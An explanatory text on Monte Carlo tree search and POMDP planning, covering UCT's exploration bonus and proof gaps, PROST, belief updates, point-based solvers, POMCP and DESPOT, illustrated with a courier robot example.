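Repeating the action with the best average makes its estimate more precise, while trying the others guards against early bad luck. A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has the same conflict, which statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published UCB1 as a solution to it in 2002. In state s the rule picks the action with the highest score

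score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) ),

where n(s) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action in s, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an action gets more tries and grows slowly while other actions get them, so UCT never abandons an action for good. Actions without any tries go first.

The form of the bonus comes from a bound on how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. If the returns are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and c is √2, the chance that an average exceeds the true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/n(s)⁴, and the same bound applies to the chance that it falls below the mean by that much.

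At Start, UCT begins by trying each route once. Suppose the short route delivers the parcel, for 50, and the long route returns 35. The two bonuses are equal, so the third simulation takes the short route, and it succeeds again. With c = 50 the scores are now

short: 50 + 50 √(ln 3 / 2) ≈ 87.1,

long: 35 + 50 √(ln 3 / 1) ≈ 87.4,

and the fourth simulation takes the long route. A greedy rule, which always picks the highest average, would stay with the short one because 50 is more than 35. Such luck is common, since two short trips in a row succeed 64% of the time.

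If the fourth simulation also returns 35, the bonuses are equal again and the fifth takes the short route. This time the robot gets lost, and the average for "short" falls to 50 + (−100 − 50)/3 = 0. If the long trips keep returning 35, UCT takes the long route for the next 25 simulations and tries the short one again on simulation 31.

With c below about 49, the fourth simulation would have taken the short route. Multiplying UCB1's constant of √2 by 150, the range of the courier's returns, would give a c of about 212 and much more exploration. *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) collects reports that UCT's performance is very sensitive to c. In one case, extensive tuning found no value that worked reasonably well in all states.

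The rule for choosing the final action also matters. Kocsis and Szepesvári return the action with the highest average, but Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, note that other programs use different rules, such as returning the action with the most simulations. After the five simulations above, the first rule would return "long", with an average of 35 against 0, and the second would return "short", with three simulations against two.

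### The first experiments

Kocsis and Szepesvári first tested UCT on P-games, artificial two-player games in which each move has a hidden number. One player's moves have numbers from 0 to 127 and the other's from −127 to 0, and the sign of the total decides the winner. They used 200 random games of 20 moves with two choices per move and 200 of eight moves with eight choices per move, with 200 runs per game. Plain Monte Carlo sampling, which picks actions uniformly, levelled off at a substantial error rate. UCT's error rate fell to zero after about as many simulations as the number of positions that alpha-beta search, the standard exact method, had to examine. The number of simulations needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of final positions. However, they had changed UCT's bonus for these games so that exploration shrank with depth, and the games involved no chance.

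In the second test, which did involve chance, a boat had to cross a grid at the lowest cost while the wind kept changing direction. The grids ranged from 2 × 2 to 40 × 40, and the largest had 38,400 states. Kocsis and Szepesvári counted how many simulator calls each method needed to bring its average error over 1,000 random states below 0.1. UCT needed far fewer than the other two methods, one of them a learning variant of RTDP, and it solved much larger grids.

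UCT had considerable help in this test, though, because it replaced rollouts with estimates of each state's value that were within 10% of the truth. Kocsis and Szepesvári made these estimates by running value iteration and then adding noise. Domshlak and Feldman repeated the comparison without these estimates, on 300 problems for each of two grid sizes, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20. UCT then did no better than flat Monte Carlo, which runs random simulations from each available action and builds no tree.

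### The convergence claim and the gap in its proof

The 2006 paper also claims that, for an MDP with a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1, with the bonus multiplied by the horizon, the bias of the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n after n simulations. It further claims that the probability of returning a wrong action falls to zero at a polynomial rate, like a power of 1/n. Both claims extend to discounted problems if the search is cut off where later rewards hardly count. For the courier, a delivery reward of 50 is worth about a quarter of a unit after 50 steps.

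The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At the lowest level, each action's returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the analysis of UCB1 applies. One level up, the distribution of returns drifts because UCB1 is still revising its choices below. Applying the analysis again requires showing that the averages passed upwards stay close to their means with very high probability.

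Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that this step fails. The longer version of the proof applies a lemma that requires certain random quantities to be conditionally independent, and they are not. The step may also be impossible to repair as stated, because the logarithmic bonus relies on large errors becoming exponentially rare. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had shown in 2009 that the regret of UCB (the reward lost by not always choosing the best action) concentrates only polynomially, even for ordinary slot machines. UCB sometimes keeps choosing the wrong action for a long time at a state low in the tree, and this happens too often for the logarithmic bonus at the state above to allow for it.

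Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a power, making the bonus proportional to n(s)^(1/4) / n(s, a)^(1/2). They proved that with this bonus the root's estimate converges, and that its error shrinks like 1/√n except for a fraction of any error in the estimates at the bottom of the tree. They showed that the proof that the original UCT never settles on a wrong action does not hold, but they did not show that it ever settles on one. They also noted that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a similar bonus, proportional to √n(s) / n(s, a).

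The new bonus leads to far more exploration. In a million simulations of the courier with c = 50, the logarithmic rule tries the short route about 160 times and the polynomial rule nearly 10,000 times. That is only 1% of the total, so the average at Start stays close to the value of the long route.

Later work treats the proof of Shah and colleagues as covering only deterministic actions, which would leave out the courier. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025, *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*) extend it to random transitions with fixed probabilities. They split each choice into two stages, in which the bonus rule selects an action and then a next state is drawn at random. Because the draws are independent, the share of simulations that reaches each next state stays close to that state's probability, so the original argument applies to the selection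 stage. In a test on a small frozen lake, both the regret at a square next to the goal and its spread over ten runs shrank with more simulations. To compute suitable constants, however, a user has to estimate the gap between the best action and the second best, which is usually unknown before planning.

*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* had also used a polynomial bonus for trees with random outcomes. Two 2026 papers extend the approach to other objectives. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* proves convergence for a version of UCT that plans for the worst case, as in a robust MDP. This version replaces the average with a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* measures return in a way that accounts for risk, so its proof must handle an estimate that isn't a simple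 average.

### A chain that defeats UCT

UCT converges in the limit, but it can take extremely long to do so. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem where this happens. An example is a road with 20 junctions, at each of which the agent can leave or go on. Leaving at the first junction gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on at all 20 gives a reward of 1.

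Until some simulation reaches the end, going on looks worse than leaving by at least 0.05 at every junction. UCT therefore goes on only when the bonus makes up the difference. If a junction has had m visits and the next one k, this requires

√(2 ln m / k) ≥ 0.05, and therefore m ≥ e^(k/800).

The number of visits to each junction is thus exponential in the number of visits to the next. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the road.

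*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof, which started the tower at the last junction, with two visits. Because e^(2/800) is barely more than 1, the inequality gives almost no bound there and the tower doesn't grow. Orseau and Munos first show that each junction must have at least twice as many visits as the next. By the time UCT finds the reward of 1, the fifth junction has therefore had at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 visits, which is enough for the inequality to give a useful bound. The fourth must have had at least e⁴⁰ visits, more than 10¹⁷, and the minimum for the third has over 100 trillion digits.

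Polynomial bonuses do not remove the problem. Coquelin and Munos analysed the same power of n(s) and n(s, a) that Shah and colleagues later used, and the number of simulations still grows doubly exponentially with the road's length. The two results are compatible because the constant in a guarantee on the rate of convergence can be enormous.

Orseau and Munos extend the lower bound to the search rule of AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, which multiplies each action's bonus by a weight from a neural network. For 20 junctions and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, which does not follow from its formula.) The proof assumes that the network gives both actions equal weight and that the search uses only the rewards it has received. The bound would not apply to a trained network that recognised the good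 road.

The chain is also an easy problem for other methods. An exhaustive search of a binary tree of depth 20 takes about a million steps, and UCT itself would not get stuck if it never revisited endings it had already reached. Until UCT finds the best path, it recommends leaving at the first junction, which gives 95% of the best possible reward. But if all the rewards for leaving were half as large, UCT would still get stuck on a long enough chain, and it would then miss about half of the best possible reward.

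Coquelin and Munos proposed safer variants. One enlarges the bonus for actions near the root, where estimates take longest to settle. Its regret grows only exponentially with depth, but it samples almost uniformly at first, even when one branch is obviously better. Another can discard a whole branch after sampling a few of its leaves, if neighbouring leaves are known to have similar rewards.

### Whether UCT solves the right problem

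Feldman and Domshlak object that UCB1 was designed for a gambler, who loses money on every bad pull. It therefore limits cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all pulls. A planner loses no real reward when a simulated action goes badly, so what matters is simple regret, the expected loss from the one action it finally recommends. Keeping cumulative regret low can slow the reduction of simple regret.

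In the courier example, UCT with the logarithmic rule has tried the short route only about 160 times after a million simulations, so the standard error of its estimate is still almost 5. Trying each route in turn would reach the same precision after 320 simulations. For a single choice between slot machines, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in 2011 that sampling each machine in turn and then picking the one with the best average reduces simple regret exponentially fast, while UCB1 reduces it only polynomially.

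Sampling all actions equally does not work in a deep tree, because the value of an early action depends on good play afterwards. Feldman and Domshlak's algorithm, BRUE, therefore picks actions at random up to a switching point, then picks the best actions known so far. The depth of the switching point changes with each simulation. BRUE updates only the action taken at that point, so earlier random moves don't distort the averages. Feldman and Domshlak proved that its simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

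BRUE's bound becomes meaningful only after a number of simulations exponential in the horizon, and in the sailing test UCT sometimes found a reasonable action sooner. A later version, BRUE_IC, removed that disadvantage. Domshlak and Feldman report that it beat UCT at every planning time on the sailing problems and came first in all five domains they took from the 2011 planning competition, with about five seconds of planning per step. On those five domains, too, flat Monte Carlo scored about the same as UCT.

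They also argue that UCT gets credit for gains that came from other components. The Go program MoGo combined UCT with a method that shares results between simulations that play the same move at different times. Its developers reported that the method was worth several thousand simulations. With the two combined, MoGo later played best when the exploration constant was set to zero, which makes UCT's action choice greedy.

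UCT has succeeded in planning partly because it samples next states, whereas applying the Bellman equation means summing over all of them. If 50 shops along the courier's way open and close independently, each action has 2⁵⁰ possible next states, but UCT draws only one at a time. *LRTDP vs. UCT for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives this as one reason why UCT suits planning problems with many outcomes, and reports that four of the five planners in the 2011 competition used it. Sampling helps less when simulations hardly ever return to the same state. Kocsis and Szepesvári acknowledge that UCT then loses its advantage over sampling without selection, because it has no earlier results to guide its choices.

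### PROST

PROST, which won that competition, shows how much additions can improve UCT. In *PROST*, Keller and Eyerich (2012) were the first to apply UCT to domain-independent probabilistic planning, where one program must handle any problem it receives. PROST reads problems in RDDL, so it has the transition probabilities as well as a simulator, and it uses these probabilities in several ways.

PROST begins by giving every new action an initial estimate, which avoids random early rollouts. To get the estimate, it determinises the problem by replacing chance outcomes with certain ones or with outcomes that the planner may choose. *PROST-DD* (Geißer and Speck, 2018) describes the standard version's heuristic as a depth-first search of the determinised problem for the largest reward within a set number of steps. If each action always had its most likely outcome, the courier's short route would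 be worth 50 and the long one 35. The initial estimates would then wrongly favour the short route because they leave out the risk of getting lost, and simulations would have to correct them.

PROST also removes superfluous actions before searching. If the courier could take the short route with its lights on or off, and the lights affected nothing, PROST would need only one of the two actions. This matters most when an agent can take several actions at once. In one 2018 competition problem, a planner could combine up to five of 269 basic actions at every step, giving more than 11 billion possibilities.

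PROST also limits the search depth, which concentrates the simulations on the steps that matter most for the next decision. It detects "reward locks", states such as goals and dead ends where nothing the agent does can change its future reward. The courier's reward locks are Delivered and Lost, and a simulation can stop as soon as it reaches either.

Later versions also changed the update step. Keller and Helmert (2013), in *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, point out that plain averages let one bad simulation distort an estimate for a long time. After the courier's five simulations, the average return at Start is 14, although the better route averages 35. If Start were inside a larger tree, UCT would pass the 14 upwards. Keller and Helmert instead weight the outcomes seen so far by their known probabilities and take the maximum over the actions. Since "short" has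 now both succeeded and failed, its estimate equals its true value of 20, and Start gets 35, the larger of the two routes' values. Their algorithm UCT\* combines this update with shorter simulations, which keeps the search close to the root. It outperformed UCT and the original PROST on the 2011 competition problems. Geißer and Speck's planner also uses UCT\* and recommends the action with the most simulations.

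PROST is still available through pyRDDLGym, a Python toolkit for RDDL problems, whose documentation recommends it for stochastic problems with a finite set of actions. PROST's depth limit remains a weak point. With a limit of one step, the courier would wrongly take the short route, as it would after a single sweep of value iteration. If the limit is too high, the simulations are spread so thinly that the choice is close to random.

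Kolobov and colleagues explain that UCT can't determine the right search depth because it never stops exploring, so there is no reliable way to tell when it has finished. Their planner, GOURMAND, instead uses LRTDP, a version of RTDP that labels states whose values have settled. It solves the problem for one step ahead, then two, then three, and records how long each takes. It uses these times to choose the greatest depth it has time for at each decision. GOURMAND outperformed PROST on the 80 problems of the 2011 competition.

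## Planning when the state is hidden

So far the courier robot has always known where it was and been uncertain only about what would happen next. Many agents are also uncertain about the current state. Suppose the short route runs through a glass corridor, where sunlight can dazzle the robot's camera and make it get lost. The corridor is sunlit with probability 1/3. The robot gets lost on the short route with probability 0.6 if the corridor is sunlit, and never if it is clear. The overall chance of getting lost is still 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2, so the earlier numbers don't change as long as the robot can't find out about the light. Now suppose it also has a third action at Start, "look", which costs 1, takes one step, and reports "sun" or "clear", correctly with probability 0.9.

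### Adding observations to the model

A POMDP has all the parts of an MDP and two more:

- a finite set of observations;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′.

The agent no longer sees the state, only an observation. In the courier problem, Start becomes two states, "Start, sunlit" and "Start, clear". Looking doesn't change the state, and O is 0.9 for the correct report and 0.1 for the wrong one. The robot still recognises Midway, Delivered and Lost with certainty. The example assumes that the light doesn't change while the robot is at Start and that errors in repeated looks are independent.

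An MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which the observation always identifies the state. At the other extreme, the observation is always the same, so the agent learns nothing about the state from it.

Karl Johan Åström described the control of Markov processes with incomplete information about the state in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published an exact method for finite horizons in 1973. The POMDP model reached artificial intelligence largely through *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). The paper's motivating example is a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner.

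### Updating a belief

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that choosing at random helps somewhat, because an agent with fixed reactions tends to get stuck in loops, but an agent needs memory to act well. It could store its whole history of actions and observations, which gets longer at every step. A belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in, summarizes that history.

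Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o. Before the observation, the probability that it has landed in s′ is the sum of P(s, a, s′)b(s) over all the states s it may have come from. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the chance of observing o in s′ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The denominator is the total probability of observing o, which is the numerator summed over all s′.

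Looking doesn't change the state, so only the observation changes the courier's belief. The probability that the corridor is sunlit and the report is "sun" is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The probability that it is clear and the report is wrongly "sun" is 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067. After a "sun" report, the belief in sunlight is 0.3 / 0.367 = 0.82. After a "clear" report, it is 0.033 / 0.633 = 0.05.

Movement changes beliefs too. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the others look identical. A move goes in the opposite direction one time in ten, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, it can rule out square 3, and its belief becomes 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After another move east without seeing the goal,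 its belief in square 4 rises to 0.74.

Given the belief, nothing else in the history helps to predict the future. This holds only if the model's probabilities are right, including the initial belief (here the courier's 1/3), which has to come from outside the model. The robot also needs the full distribution, not just the most likely state. That state is "clear", with probability 2/3, and a robot that treated it as certain would take the short route, which is worth only 20.

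### A POMDP is an MDP over beliefs

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs have the Markov property. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same. The reward for an action is its expected reward R(s, a) in each state, averaged over the belief. Each possible observation leads to one next belief, with the probability of that observation. If the courier looks when its belief in sunlight is 1/3, for example, it moves to the belief 0.82 with probability 0.37 and to 0.05 with probability 0.63. With b′ for the belief after action a and observation o, the Bellman equation becomes

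V\*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V\*(b′) ].

In this formulation, the reward is averaged over the agent's belief about which state it is in. If the model is correct, this average is the true expected reward. The agent can't raise it by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, because its belief follows from its observations by Bayes' rule.

Value iteration doesn't work directly on the new MDP, because its table would need a row for each of infinitely many beliefs. A belief is one number between 0 and 1 when there are two states, and a point in a 999-dimensional space when there are 1,000.

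### Three plans and three lines

The courier's optimal value is still easy to work out by hand. Let p be the probability that the corridor is sunlit. In sunlight the short route is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, and in a clear corridor it is worth 50. The long route is worth 34.5 either way. If the robot looks first, it then takes the long route after "sun" and the short route after "clear". This plan is worth

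−1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 34.5 − 0.1 × 40) = 23.3 in sunlight, and

−1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 34.5 + 0.9 × 50) = 42.6 in a clear corridor.

| Plan | Value if sunlit | Value if clear | Value at belief p | Value at p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −40 | 50 | 50 − 90p | 20 |
| Long | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Look first | 23.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 − 19.3p | 36.2 |

Each plan's value is an average of two numbers weighted by p and 1 − p, so its graph against p is a straight line. The optimal value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. The line for "short" is highest when p is below 0.105, the line for "look first" when p is between 0.105 and 0.42, and the line for "long" when p is above 0.42. The robot should follow the plan with the highest line, so at p = 1/3 it should look first.

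A second look is never worthwhile. If p is between the thresholds, a "sun" report raises it to at least 0.51 and a "clear" report lowers it to 0.07 or less, so one look settles the best route.

Taking the highest of several straight lines at each point gives a curve made of straight pieces that bends only upwards. The optimal value of any finite-horizon POMDP has this shape, called piecewise linear and convex. Convexity reflects the benefit of knowing more. Near p = 0 or p = 1, the agent is nearly certain of the state and can choose an action that suits it, while in the middle it has to compromise.

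This is why a POMDP doesn't need a separate reward for gathering information. Looking changes the belief from 1/3 to either 0.82, where the optimal value is 34.5, or 0.05, where it is 45.3. Their probability-weighted average is 41.3, compared with 34.5 for the best route without looking, so the information is worth 6.8. Looking reduces the reward by 1, and the one-step delay loses another 4.1 through discounting, which leaves a gain of 1.7. If the sensor were right only 80% of the time, looking first would be worth 33.0, and the robot should take the long route without looking.

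Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask a question uses time and energy, and one that crashes into a wall learns that it is in a dead end.

The QMDP heuristic misjudges the value of information because it assumes that the agent will see the true state after its next action, whatever that action is. Suppose the courier could also wait at no cost. QMDP would assume that waiting reveals the light, and would value waiting at 0.9 × (1/3 × 34.5 + 2/3 × 50) = 40.4. Looking would be worth 1 less because of its cost, so the courier would wait forever and learn nothing. In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) found that QMDP computed policies extremely quickly on three maze problems, but the policies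 were clearly worse than the best available.

### Exact solution and its growth

A policy tree gives a first action, then the next action for each possible observation, and so on for a fixed number of steps. A small example is "look, then take the long route after 'sun' and the short route after 'clear'". A tree's α-vector lists its value in each state, which is (23.3, 42.6) for this example. A finite horizon allows only finitely many trees, so value iteration can store a set of α-vectors instead of an infinite table.

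Each sweep of value iteration builds trees one step deeper by combining a first action with one of the old trees for each observation. With |A| actions, |Ω| observations and N old trees, this gives |A| × N^|Ω| new ones. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the method with the tiger problem, which became a standard example. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives 10. Opening either door also places the tiger at random again. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees and over 14 million four-step trees.

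Most of these trees are not the best at any belief, so the algorithm can discard them. The tiger problem needs only five of its 27 two-step trees. In the courier problem, "look, then take the short route whatever the report" is worth 44 − 81p. It is worse than "short" when p is below 2/3 and worse than "long" when p is above 0.12, so it is never the best plan, even though neither of those plans beats it at every belief. Checking whether a tree is never the best takes one linear program per tree.

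The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues starts with a few trees and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which some other tree would do better. It adds the best tree for that belief and repeats until no witness remains, which avoids generating all the trees. The algorithm was faster than earlier methods but still became impractical with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

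The best policy can be much simpler than the computation that finds it. For the tiger problem with discounting and no time limit, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other, when the agent is 97% sure. The agent needs only a counter and never has to compute a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. There is no known limit, based on the size of the problem, on how much memory the best policy needs, and some two-state problems require a counter that can grow without bound.

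### How hard POMDPs are

An MDP whose states are listed explicitly can be solved in polynomial time, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and researchers generally believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Polynomial memory is enough because a planner can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon. Pineau and colleagues call this growth the curse of history. Tag, a benchmark they introduced, has 5 actions and 30 observations, so there are 150⁵, or about 76 billion, possible histories of five steps.

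The curse of history is separate from the curse of dimensionality, which comes from the number of states. Pineau and colleagues point out that robots could already track beliefs over a million states in real time, but exact planning seemed infeasible with more than a few dozen.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable without a fixed horizon, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. One source of the difficulty is that the digits of a belief's probabilities can store an unlimited amount of information. Discounting makes the result less serious in practice, because a long enough finite horizon approximates the discounted value as closely as desired. A program can therefore find the value to within 0.01, for example, but it can't always determine whether the value exceeds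 an exact threshold.

### Point-based solvers

Most beliefs never arise in practice, so point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, plans for only a finite set of them. It keeps at most one α-vector for each belief in the set, the best one at that belief. There are therefore never more vectors than chosen beliefs, and each sweep takes polynomial time. Because an α-vector gives the value of a plan in every state, the vectors can also be used at beliefs outside the set.

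The choice of beliefs can determine whether the solver finds the best plan. Suppose it already has the value of Midway and uses only the belief 1/3. The first sweep finds that "long" is the best action there and keeps only its vector. In the next sweep, looking appears to have no benefit, because the only plan available afterwards is "long", whatever the report, so the solver never chooses to look. If the set of beliefs also contains 0.05 and 0.82, the two beliefs that a look can lead to, the first sweep keeps the vector for "short" at 0.05, and the second finds the value of 36.2 for looking.

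Pineau and colleagues proved that PBVI's error, compared with the exact value for the same horizon, is at most

(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest expected one-step rewards and δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in the set, adding up the differences in probability over all states. For the courier the rewards range from −40 to 50 and the bound is 9,000δ. A guarantee of an error below 1 would require about 9,000 evenly spaced beliefs, although three are enough to find the right value at 1/3. The bound also holds if δ covers only the beliefs that the agent can reach, so PBVI simulates actions and observations from the beliefs it has and prefers new ones that are likely to reduce the error most.

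PBVI's main test was Tag, in which a robot chases a fleeing target through a grid of 29 positions. The robot can see the target only when they are in the same position. Tag has 870 states, about ten times as many as most POMDP benchmarks at the time.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008), a later point-based solver, narrows the set of beliefs further by concentrating on those the agent can reach if it acts optimally. These can't be known beforehand, because finding them is nearly the same as solving the problem. SARSOP therefore keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and samples where the upper bound is highest. When one action's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, it discards the worse action and everything that follows from it.

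In the courier problem, SARSOP can quickly rule out a second look. An easy upper bound on the value of that look assumes, as QMDP does, that the agent will see the state from the next step on. At belief 0.82, the bound is 32.6, less than the 34.5 of the long route. At belief 0.05, it is 43.3, less than the 45.3 of the short route. SARSOP therefore never has to explore the beliefs that further looks would lead to.

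Kurniawati and colleagues ran SARSOP on six robot tasks with up to 15,517 states and compared it with HSVI2, one of the fastest solvers of the time. On an underwater navigation task with 2,653 states, SARSOP took 72 seconds to reach a reward that HSVI2 took 720 seconds to reach. On Tag, SARSOP scored −6.13 after 6 seconds, while HSVI2 had reached only −6.40 after two hours. HSVI2 was faster on RockSample, where a rover has to find out which rocks on a grid are valuable. HSVI2's implementation exploited the fact that the rover's position is always known.

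Theory explains only part of this success. If a small number of sample beliefs lie close to every belief the agent can reach, a good approximation is provably quick to compute. SARSOP relies on the weaker condition that few beliefs are reachable under an optimal policy. Kurniawati and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard under this condition alone, so SARSOP depends on heuristics that work well on the tasks tested.

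### Planning from samples

SARSOP plans offline, before the robot acts, and must represent beliefs over all the states. The best-known online planner is POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010 in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP applies UCT to a tree of histories instead of states, and it needs a simulator that returns an observation as well as a next state and a reward. Each simulation runs as in UCT, except that it starts from a state drawn at random from the current belief, follows the branch for whatever observation the simulator returns, and stores the simulated state at each history it passes through.

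POMCP estimates the belief from simulated states, without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose 900 courier simulations begin with a look, 300 of them in sunlight and 600 in a clear corridor. About 30 of the sunlit ones and 540 of the clear ones receive a "clear" report. The states stored at the history "look, clear" are therefore about 5% sunlit, which is the correct belief. When the real robot looks and receives a "clear" report, these stored states, called particles, become its new belief, and POMCP keeps the matching part of the tree for the next search.

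With too few particles, the method can wrongly rule out the true state. If the new belief consisted of only 20 particles, each with a 5% chance of being sunlit, none would be sunlit about a third of the time. The robot would then be certain that the corridor was clear, and no later report could change that. Silver and Veness reduce the risk by adding randomly altered copies of existing particles.

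POMCP can plan in problems far larger than earlier general solvers could handle. On RockSample with a 15 × 15 grid and 15 rocks, which has 225 × 2¹⁵, or 7.4 million, states, it scored 15.3, compared with 7.6 for simulations without a tree. On PocMan, a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states in which the player can't see the whole maze, it scored over 300 with some built-in knowledge of the game, compared with 230 for simulations without a tree. On a Battleship game with 10¹⁸ states, however, the tree added little. Offline solvers still did better where they could run. On 11 × 11 RockSample, SARSOP scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of offline computation, and POMCP scored 20.0 with one second per move.

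Silver and Veness's convergence proof for POMCP treats each history as a state of an MDP and then applies the 2006 analysis of UCT. Shah and colleagues found a gap in that analysis, which also affects the POMCP proof. Like UCT, POMCP is extremely slow on problems where a good path looks bad until its end.

Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) designed *DESPOT* to avoid this weakness. The planner first draws a fixed number K of scenarios. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions always has the same result in it. The search tree contains every action, but only the observations that occur in some scenario. For Tag, a full tree of depth five has about 76 billion histories at its lowest level, while a tree with 500 scenarios has at most 1.6 million. DESPOT guides its search with upper and lower bounds on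 the value of each node instead of choosing actions by UCB1.

With few scenarios, a plan may do well only because of which ones were drawn. If a planner for the courier drew three scenarios, the corridor would be clear in all of them 30% of the time, and the short route would seem to be worth 50. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty for every decision point in a plan, so it chooses a complicated plan over a simple one only if the complicated plan's estimated value is clearly higher. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of scenarios needed for a nearly optimal result depends on the size of a good policy and only logarithmically on the number of actions and observations. The guarantee is therefore weak when every good policy is large.

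They gave both online planners one second per step and compared average total rewards, which were discounted except on PocMan:

| Problem | States | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 10 | −7.40 | −20.00 | −7.40 |
| Tag | 870 | −6.03 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | did not run | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| RockSample (11, 11) | 247,808 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| RockSample (15, 15) | 7,372,800 | did not run | 12.23 | 18.64 |
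| PocMan | about 10⁵⁶ | did not run | 294 | 318 |

Ye and colleagues designed Bridge Crossing, in which a person crosses a narrow bridge in the dark, to expose the worst case of UCT. It is the smallest problem in the table, with ten states, but POMCP did badly on it. Laser Tag is a version of Tag in which the robot is unsure of its own position. It has fewer than 5,000 states but about 1.5 million possible observations, and SARSOP failed on it because there were so many observations.

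The comparison is not entirely even. In Laser Tag, DESPOT's default policy avoided walls and doubling back, and POMCP's did not. POMCP also scored lower on RockSample than Silver and Veness had reported (12.2 instead of 15.3 on the largest version), which Ye and colleagues say may be due to differences in settings and hardware. DESPOT scored 18.6 on that version, higher than both figures, even though its default policy of always moving east was weaker than POMCP's.

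### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Online sampling remains the usual approach to large POMDPs. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, report that offline solvers still have difficulty with large state spaces, such as that of a room full of movable objects, and with large or continuous sets of observations. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) uses POMCP to plan a drone's search for ground targets, with an explicit formula for the probability of each observation.

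Many robots avoid POMDPs. According to Wertheim and Brafman, these systems plan as if the state were known and actions were deterministic, and they replan whenever an observation is unexpected. This takes much less computation, but such a planner doesn't choose actions to gather information. A courier robot that planned this way would assume the corridor was clear, take the short route and replan only after getting lost.

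Sampling is limited partly by the number of simulations. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the error of Monte Carlo estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. In the courier problem, returns from looking first have a standard deviation of about 19, and looking first is only 1.7 better than the long route. After 100 simulations the standard error is 1.9, larger than the gap, and reducing it to half the gap takes about 500. Rao-Blackwellisation reduces this noise by sampling only some of the variables and computing the rest of the belief exactly. For the courier, this would mean calculating the beliefs of 0.82 and 0.05 with Bayes' rule instead of estimating them by counting particles.

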